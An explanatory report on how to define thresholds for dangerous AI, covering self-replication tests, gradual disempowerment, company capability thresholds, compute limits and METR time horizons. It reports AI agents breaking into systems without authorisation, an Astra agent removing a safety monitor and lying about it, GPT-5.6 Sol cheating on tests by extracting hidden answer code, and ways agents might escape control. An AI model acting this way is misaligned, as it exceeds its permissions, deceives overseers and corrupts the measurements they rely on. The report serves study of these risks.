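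AISI tests some of the skills a model would need to replicate itself, such as buying computing power and passing the identity checks that financial services require. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of these tests. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. But AISI judged that models were "unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions". The tests are simplified, and models did worse on the later stages, such as keeping access to a computer after copying themselves onto it. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that AISI had no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously.

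The chance of failure also grows with each stage, as it does in a long cyberattack. A model that succeeded at each of four stages 60% of the time would complete all four only 13% of the time, and it would have to stay undetected throughout.

In May 2026, Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI abilities, tested agents on a chain of deliberately vulnerable computers. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports that the agents broke in, copied a model across and launched working replicas that could continue the attack. Outside experts told Live Science they were more worried about criminals using such agents than about AI getting out of control by itself.

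The agents in the experiment were told to replicate, so it tested whether they could, and doesn't show whether they would without being told. The Decoder reports that Claude and GPT models couldn't access their own parameters, the numbers that make up a model, so they installed copies of Qwen, a model that anyone can download. Palisade's simulation of a wider outbreak produced 13,000 replicas in twelve hours, but it assumed an unlimited supply of targets.

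Replication by itself doesn't require general intelligence. Conficker, a self-copying program that appeared in 2008, infected millions of computers, and some were still infected a decade later. It was far from a catastrophe, partly because defenders knew what to look for. An AI system that could rewrite itself whenever someone blocked it would be much harder to remove. If it also had to earn money, deceive banks and keep data centres running while governments hunted for it, it would need many of the abilities used to define AGI.

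But a single agent might not need all of them. In the Hugging Face attack, some agents looked for credentials while others looked for security flaws or organised the work, and together they did things that none could have done alone. More attempts also make an escape more likely. If each of 700 agents had an independent 1% chance of escaping for good, at least one would almost certainly succeed. Their chances wouldn't actually be independent, though, since whatever stopped one agent would often stop the rest.

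The incidents are therefore strong evidence that agents can do unauthorised damage before anyone agrees that AGI exists. They are much weaker evidence that people could permanently lose control of agents, because nobody has tested one against a determined effort to remove it.

### Small harms that build up

An existential catastrophe is one that causes human extinction or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. People usually imagine AI causing one suddenly. In a thought experiment by Bostrom, a superintelligent machine with the goal of making paperclips kills everyone because people might switch it off and their bodies contain useful atoms. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls the risk of such a sudden catastrophe *decisive* and contrasts it with *accumulative* risk, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse it can't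 recover from.

Suppose fake videos have destroyed a country's trust in the news, cyberattacks have weakened its banks, and automation has put millions of people out of work. A disputed election that the country would once have survived might then lead to civil war. This could be an existential catastrophe only if similar failures spread around the world and were permanent.

The disruptions Kasirzadeh lists, including misinformation, surveillance, discrimination and cyberattacks, don't require AGI, and existing AI systems already contribute to them. The philosopher Toby Ord uses "existential catastrophe" only for a single decisive event. That definition would exclude a collapse that builds up from these disruptions, though the collapse would be just as harmful to the people living through it.

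But societies also repair themselves, so the hypothesis holds only if the damage outpaces the repairs. After the financial crisis of 2008, regulators made banks hold more capital. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's population, and Europe recovered. Recovery may be harder in today's more interconnected world, because failures may spread faster and leave fewer healthy places to help, but this doesn't show where the point of no return lies. Accumulative risk doesn't depend on the AGI threshold, but it does depend on this other threshold, which nobody has located and which Kasirzadeh leaves to other work to estimate.

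In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), Ben Bucknall and Shiri Dori-Hacohen make the more modest claim that AI could make other catastrophes more likely, much as high blood pressure makes a stroke more likely. They concentrate on how AI changes the balance of power between states, companies and citizens, and how it affects the information people rely on. Neither effect requires abilities that AI doesn't yet have.

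Even a small effect of this kind could matter. If AI-generated rumours raised the annual chance of nuclear war from 0.1% to 0.15%, the chance of at least one war over a century would rise from about 10% to about 14%.

Nobody knows how large the effect is, or even whether it raises or lowers the risk. AI might create a false alarm, but it might also help a government spot one, and it might speed up the design of vaccines. Almost any major technology could count as a risk factor by similar reasoning. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen present their claim as a hypothesis. It is a good reason to measure these effects, but it isn't yet evidence that AI has raised the risk overall.

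### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a way for humanity to lose control without any collapse or rebellion. Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees this.
2. They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human workers and thinkers.
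3. If AI replaces people in these roles, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. AI may also pursue harmful incentives that already exist, such as the profits of a harmful industry, more effectively than people do.
5. Losses in one area cause losses in others. Companies that grow rich from AI can use their money to change the law, for example.
6. In the end, people may be unable to direct important decisions or even to secure what they need to live.

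In the United States, wages and other payments for labour have stayed at around 60% of national income for more than a century, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. Companies therefore have to sell what workers want to buy. If AI did most of the work, much less money would reach households unless the government redistributed income on a large scale. A government that taxed AI companies instead of workers would also have less reason to listen to its citizens.

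The result might not look like a disaster at first. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable but lose their influence over a booming economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can't afford land, energy or food because AI systems outbid them. They think the competitive pressure on firms to hand decisions to AI would make either outcome hard to prevent.

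One objection is that people can have influence without doing paid work. Pensioners, for example, vote, own property and are a powerful political group in many countries. If AI systems reliably did what their owners wanted, the owners could instruct them to protect human interests. Some people might then become far too powerful, but humanity as a whole wouldn't lose control. Kulveit and colleagues reply that AI would work too quickly and on too large a scale for owners to supervise it, and that making each system obey its owner would not fix the incentives that drive the economy.

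The argument depends most on its third step. Norway has earned enormous sums from oil without becoming a dictatorship, which suggests that a government can keep serving its citizens when much of its income doesn't come from their work. But Norway was a well-established democracy before it found oil, and Norwegians can still go on strike. No large society has ever managed without human labour, so historical comparisons are only partial. The danger is serious, but the argument doesn't show that people would fail to use their votes and property to prevent it.

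Gradual disempowerment doesn't require a sudden jump in ability or a single system that can do everything, because many specialised systems could together replace people. But the full version requires AI to outcompete people in "almost all societal functions", including decision-making and companionship, which is at least as broad as what OpenAI's Charter requires. AI that could do only a third of all work might reduce people's bargaining power without making them dispensable. The risk therefore depends on broad ability, but not on anyone identifying when AGI arrives. Governments could watch for it by tracking labour's share of income.

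### Whether talk of AGI distracts from present harms

Other harms have already happened. In 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission brought a complaint against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which had used facial recognition between 2012 and 2020 to look for suspected shoplifters. According to the complaint, the system produced thousands of false matches, and staff followed, searched or publicly accused innocent customers, including an 11-year-old girl. The complaint also alleged that false matches were more likely in shops in mainly Black and Asian areas. Rite Aid disputed the allegations but accepted a five-year ban on using the technology for surveillance.

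A program that compares faces is very narrow AI. Some critics think that discussion of AGI and human extinction draws attention away from cases like this. In 2023, the researchers Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell replied to an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI. They wrote that the harms come from the actions of people and companies, and that it is dangerous to be distracted by imagined utopias or apocalypses. *Nature* argued in an editorial that year that talk of AI destroying humanity benefits technology companies and hinders regulation of the harm AI is doing now.

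Their case is strongest where people compete for something scarce. If a parliamentary committee has time for five hearings, each one it holds on extinction leaves one fewer for facial recognition. Stories about a machine that escapes control may also make a company's decision to install a faulty product seem less important. Some people on the other side do treat present harms as less serious. Kasirzadeh cites an interview in which the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that Gebru's concerns were not as "existentially serious" as his own.

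In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested one part of the argument with three survey experiments on a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits, and then said how worried they were about various risks. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Throughout the experiments, participants worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

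This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry, so that a new fear must replace an old one, but weak evidence about budgets and agendas. A newspaper editor may cut a story about facial recognition to make room for one about extinction, even if readers who see its headline remain just as worried about facial recognition. The experiments also measured responses to a few headlines, not to years of coverage. To test the rest of the claim, researchers would need to track research grants, news coverage and lawmakers' time, and estimate how these would have changed without talk of AGI.

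The Rite Aid case shows that regulators can act on a present harm while people are discussing the risk of human extinction from AI. The commission announced the case in December 2023, seven months after hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a widely reported statement about that risk. One case can't show whether regulators would have done more if there had been no such discussion.

### Near-term and long-term risks

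In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone argue against dividing the field into "near-term" and "long-term" concerns because the division mixes up four separate questions: how advanced the AI is, when its effects occur, how certain they are and how extreme they would be. People often assume that the answers go together, so that present systems cause small, certain harms and future ones cause extreme, speculative harms.

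The harms described by these various authors and investigators don't fit that pattern.

| Harm | AI required | When it occurs | Certainty | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False accusations at Rite Aid | Narrow, existing | Already | Described in an official complaint | Serious for the people accused |
| Unauthorised break-ins by agents | Existing | Already | Well documented | Limited so far |
| Accumulative collapse | Mostly existing | Perhaps over decades | Speculative | Extreme |
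| Gradual disempowerment | Much broader than now | Perhaps over decades | Speculative | Extreme |

Accumulative collapse, for instance, is near-term if the label refers to the AI involved and long-term if it refers to the consequences. So two researchers could agree on all four of its features and still argue about whether it is a long-term risk.

Even with better categories, a funder has limited money and time and must choose between a study of facial recognition and a study of superintelligence. But some work helps with both kinds of problem. The Decoder reports that after the Hugging Face attack, METR urged AI companies to keep systematic records of their agents' misbehaviour and investigate the most serious cases, preferably with independent researchers. A regulator could require similar records from shops that use facial recognition, and staff who learned to investigate false accusations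 would be better prepared to investigate an agent that had broken into a company.

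## Thresholds for particular dangerous capabilities

Companies and governments that want to act before a system does serious damage can't wait for everyone to agree about AGI. Some have set narrower thresholds, based on one dangerous ability or on the computing power used to train a model. Others look at the length of the tasks a system can complete. A *capability threshold* is a stated level of one ability, such as carrying out cyberattacks, that triggers specified safeguards.

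### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI rates its models under a voluntary policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, whose two main levels are High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a High model removes an obstacle to large-scale attacks, for example by automating the search for useful software flaws. OpenAI says it won't release a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. For a Critical model, it also requires safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

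A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can do either of the following:

- Without human help, find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks that exploit them, at every level of severity.
- Devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and began monitoring the model's reasoning for risky actions during training and testing. On 1 September, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was Critical, the first of its models to get that rating.

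Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known flaws. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better than Sol on these and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system, starting from an ordinary user's account.

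This is strong evidence of a dangerous ability, but "many" systems is as vague as "most" work in OpenAI's Charter. OpenAI described successful attacks on browser software and an operating system but didn't say how many systems would be enough. The vagueness did less harm because OpenAI tightened its security while Astra was still a borderline case. A company that acts as soon as it can't rule out that a model has crossed the threshold doesn't need to know exactly where the threshold is. This approach will sometimes delay a harmless model, but that may be worth it.

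OpenAI judged both Astra's abilities and its own safeguards. In tests with prompts designed to get around its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for Sol. Against Astra, an attacker making ten independent attempts would have about a 59% chance of getting at least one through. Real attackers would also face filters and account monitoring, so this isn't an estimate of how often they would succeed. Whether safeguards work "sufficiently" well is still a matter of judgement.

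OpenAI also set a trap, based on the Hugging Face attack, that gave models a very hard task and an opportunity to break into surrounding systems instead. Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra in none. In October, however, OpenAI disclosed that an Astra agent had removed a safety monitor from some code and lied about it, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). Astra's good behaviour in the trap was therefore a poor predictor of its behaviour elsewhere.

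OpenAI can still release a model that it rates Critical. On 5 November, it gave GPT-6 Cyber that rating and released the model to a small group of vetted customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers had used the model to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, which Mozilla began to fix. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework.

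### Anthropic's chemical and biological levels

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for AI help with chemical and biological weapons. The thresholds differ in who gets the help and what they can make with it.

| Threshold | Who gets the help | What the AI enables |
|---|---|---|
| Non-novel weapons | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Significant help in making or obtaining, and then using, a weapon that could cause a catastrophe |
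| Novel weapons | A well-funded team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes | Designing and using a new weapon without recruiting one of the few hundred leading specialists it would otherwise need |

For novel weapons, Anthropic sets the level of harm at an event at least as bad as COVID-19, and it compares the team with one that has only the best AI models of 2023. These definitions measure *uplift*, which is how much better people do with an AI system than with the other tools they have. Anthropic specifies the people, the harm and a date for the comparison, which settles several questions that the Charter leaves open, although "significantly" is still vague.

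Testing whether an AI system meets these definitions is much harder than stating them. Researchers cannot ethically let volunteers finish a weapon, and few could recruit dozens of well-funded teams for a controlled trial. Testers therefore have to use stand-ins such as exam questions and harmless laboratory work. The large trial with beginners was too small to settle even the basic question of whether AI helped them.

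Anthropic's main protections at these levels include filters that block dangerous answers, limits on who can use a model without the filters, and rewards for people who find ways to bypass the filters. Anthropic first applied these protections to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, though it hadn't concluded that it had. OpenAI used the same reasoning for Astra a year later.

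Anthropic also revises its thresholds, and in May 2026 it rewrote the one for novel weapons to reflect the threat more accurately. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the February 2026 version dropped its references to cyber operations, which Anthropic had been assessing without making them a formal category. A model with Astra's hacking skills would therefore be Critical under OpenAI's policy, while Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold.

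### What crossing a line commits a company to

In its original 2023 policy, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that would keep the risk acceptable. It dropped that promise in February 2026. It now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. For novel weapons, for example, Anthropic says it will extend its existing protections to more uses, but it recommends that the industry adopt security strong enough to stop well-resourced thieves from stealing a model, without committing to do so alone.

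Anthropic still commits to delaying development in two situations. One is when it has, or is about to have, a model that crosses its threshold for automating AI research, and it also has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. The other is when it has strong evidence that all its competitors with such models can make a good case that they have contained the risk. In most other situations it would "strongly consider" a pause.

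Anthropic argues that if one careful company stops while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, takes significant responsibility for the change. He says Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy but had let people believe it was binding itself. Many outsiders concluded that the company had broken its word, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Williams and Freund were critical at first, then decided that admitting the limits was better than keeping a promise Anthropic probably wouldn't honour.

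Williams and Freund also describe a problem with any threshold judged by the party it would restrict. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a line could mean expensive safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to declare it. If a declaration required less of the company, an honest one would be more likely but would also have less effect. An outside judge would avoid this trade-off. Anthropic now publishes regular risk reports, but outside review is compulsory only in limited circumstances, and Williams and Freund say the company is still largely "grading its own homework".

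The threshold for automating AI research has been especially hard to define. Anthropic considers it crossed if models could replace all of its researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the company observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate, plausibly because of automation. For example, if computing power and efficiency each normally triple in a year, for a combined ninefold gain, twice the normal rate would mean an 81-fold gain in a year. Anthropic revised this threshold in April 2026 and again in July, when it said the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize".

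On 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company as saying that it based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, didn't meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Both statements can be true, because only the earlier one was about a particular model. But it is hard for outsiders to check a threshold that a company can meet before any of its models does.

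One outside group, METR, had access to extensive private data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Even specialists with the same evidence may disagree about when a company has crossed such a threshold.

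### Training compute

Lawmakers can avoid much of this judgement by basing the threshold on the amount of computation used in training. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single calculations such as a multiplication). The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model for serious risks and reduce them, keep it secure and report serious incidents.

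A common estimate of the computation needed to train a language model is six operations per parameter (one of the numbers that make up the model) per token of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the threshold of 10²⁵. A model with 120 billion parameters trained on the same text would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵, just above the threshold, though it might be hardly any more dangerous.

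This threshold is precise because legislators picked a number, as they did for the age of adulthood. California's 2025 law on advanced AI sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. A developer can estimate the figure before training starts, and the model's behavior can't affect it, but outsiders still need the developer's records to check it.

The count is only a proxy for danger, and it misses a lot:

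- Methods improve. If the computing power needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that took 4 × 10²⁵ operations in 2024 would take 10²⁵ in 2026 and fall below the line in 2027.
- A model can do better with more time to reason or with better software around it. Astra's two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 came from the same training.
- A specialised model, such as one trained on genetic sequences, may need far less computing power than a chatbot and still be more useful to someone designing a pathogen.

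The Act provides ways to correct some of these errors. A developer can argue that its model doesn't pose systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission can designate a smaller model that does. The number is therefore most useful for deciding which models regulators should examine first.

### Task length

METR's measure, the *time horizon*, is closer to what a system can do. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a system completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) stresses that this isn't how long the system can keep running. A model might take ten minutes to finish a task that takes a programmer eight hours.

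METR gives a model over 100 software tasks, which take people from a few minutes to about a day, and records how often it succeeds at each. It then fits a curve of this form:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log_2 h-\log_2 t)}}$$

Here *t* is how long the task takes a person, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and β (beta) sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses logarithms, each doubling of task length counts as an equal step. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives a 50% chance of success. If *h* is 8 hours and β is 0.6, the model should complete 86% of one-hour tasks and 23% of 32-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be only about 1.6 hours, so the 8-hour figure is a poor guide for an employer who needs reliability.

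METR's (2026) estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how METR treated the model's attempts to cheat. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
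| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | – |

A hypothetical example shows why the numbers are so far apart. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at 16-hour tasks. It succeeds honestly in two, fails honestly in two and cheats in six. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if those attempts are excluded and 80% if they count as successes. On a curve with β at 0.6, these rates correspond to horizons of about 3, 16 and 79 hours. The treatment of cheating matters most for long tasks, because there are few of them and each strongly influences the curve.

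None of the three rules is clearly right. Counting cheating as failure may understate what the model could have done honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with programming skill when it may only have found the answer, though breaking into a test is also a worrying ability. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

METR considers none of these figures robust. Based on other test scores and the long-term trend, it judged that Sol was not far ahead of existing models and could not fully automate AI research. OpenAI supplied some of those scores and had the legal right to block conclusions based on private information, though METR says OpenAI's review didn't change its conclusions.

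If a regulator required extra safeguards at a horizon of 40 hours, Sol would need them under two of the three rules. Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive to build and to time with human experts. The measure also covers only software work, so a long horizon doesn't show whether a system could help someone make a weapon.

### How the lines compare with AGI

A threshold should be determinate, testable and significant, and each of these lines does better on some of the three than on others.

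| Line | Determinate? | Testable? | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Critical cyber level | Partly, since "many" and "well-protected" are vague | Largely, by having experts set the model against real software | Yes, it names a harm and requires safeguards during development |
| Anthropic's weapons levels | Partly, since "significantly" is vague | Only through stand-ins | Yes, but crossing one no longer commits Anthropic to stop |
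| The EU's 10²⁵ operations | Yes | Yes, with honest records | It triggers legal duties but is a rough guide to harm |
| A 40-hour time horizon | Yes, once the tasks and scoring rule are fixed | Not reliably for the strongest models | Only if someone attaches an action to it |

Compute thresholds are the easiest to measure but the least closely connected to harm. Developers can count operations exactly, but nobody can stage an epidemic or a blackout as a test. Definitions of AGI face the same difficulty, and no particular harm follows from meeting them. A company can respond to even a vague threshold for cyberattacks by improving its cybersecurity, but it can't work out what to protect from a vague threshold for AGI.

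### The case for a general measure

A list of thresholds covers only the dangers that somebody thought to include. The models that attacked Hugging Face were all below OpenAI's Critical level, since Astra was the first to reach it and was not involved. Rating each model separately gave little warning of what hundreds of agents could do together.

A list of separate thresholds can also miss dangerous combinations of abilities. Suppose an attack requires three abilities, each with a threshold set at a 90% success rate. A model that scores 80% on all three would cross no threshold but would complete the attack about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51%). A model that scores 95% on one and 10% on the other two would cross a threshold but complete the attack only about 1% of the time.

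Anyone who wants to slow AI down as a whole also needs a measure of overall progress. Anthropic's threshold for AI research depends on one, because it refers to the rate of improvement in "aggregate capabilities".

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. Its logarithm is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of 0.69, and a lower value means better prediction. The Vanguard USA reports OpenAI's log-perplexities of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, measured on private code. Pachocki said that models began to solve open mathematics problems at about 0.76, and he expected further major abilities between 0.68 and 0.7.

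Pachocki proposes that developers agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they can monitor AI behaviour better. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published later that month, OpenAI called perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ and proposed using it alongside other tests. Unlike most definitions of AGI, a perplexity threshold is an exact number and needs no comparison group of humans. But Pachocki lists serious weaknesses: companies measure perplexity on different texts, the number doesn't correspond to any particular task, and reasoning before an answer makes a model more capable without lowering its perplexity. No other developer was reported to have agreed to the plan.

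The best reply to the argument about combinations is to test whole attacks, as the British government's 32-step network simulation does. Such tests still miss attacks nobody has imagined, but a general measure can help by showing when to test again. Under its 2024 policy, Anthropic reassessed its models after a fourfold increase in effective computing power (which takes better methods into account) or after six months of other improvements. Using a general measure this way doesn't require anyone to decide whether a model is an AGI.

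One reason to keep the word "AGI" is political. Most voters won't follow an argument about Anthropic's two weapons levels, but many of them can ask whether a company should be allowed to build a machine that matches people at almost everything. A familiar word may also help governments start talks before they agree on the details.

The danger is that two countries could promise to stop before AGI and then each continue development under its own definition. OpenAI still describes its mission in terms of AGI, but when it called for international rules in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, it asked for common measurements and incident reports.

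The Chemical Weapons Convention is a precedent for combining a broad term with specific ones. It bans any toxic chemical intended for use as a weapon and separately lists particular chemicals for inspectors to check. The Novichok nerve agent used in Salisbury, England, in 2018 wasn't on the lists at the time, but the general ban covered it. That ban works because it depends on what people intend to do with a chemical, so nobody has to set a threshold for toxicity. A treaty on AI could similarly ban building or using any system to cause mass casualties, and list particular abilities for inspectors to test. A ban on AGI would instead depend on a level of ability, which negotiators would have to agree on.
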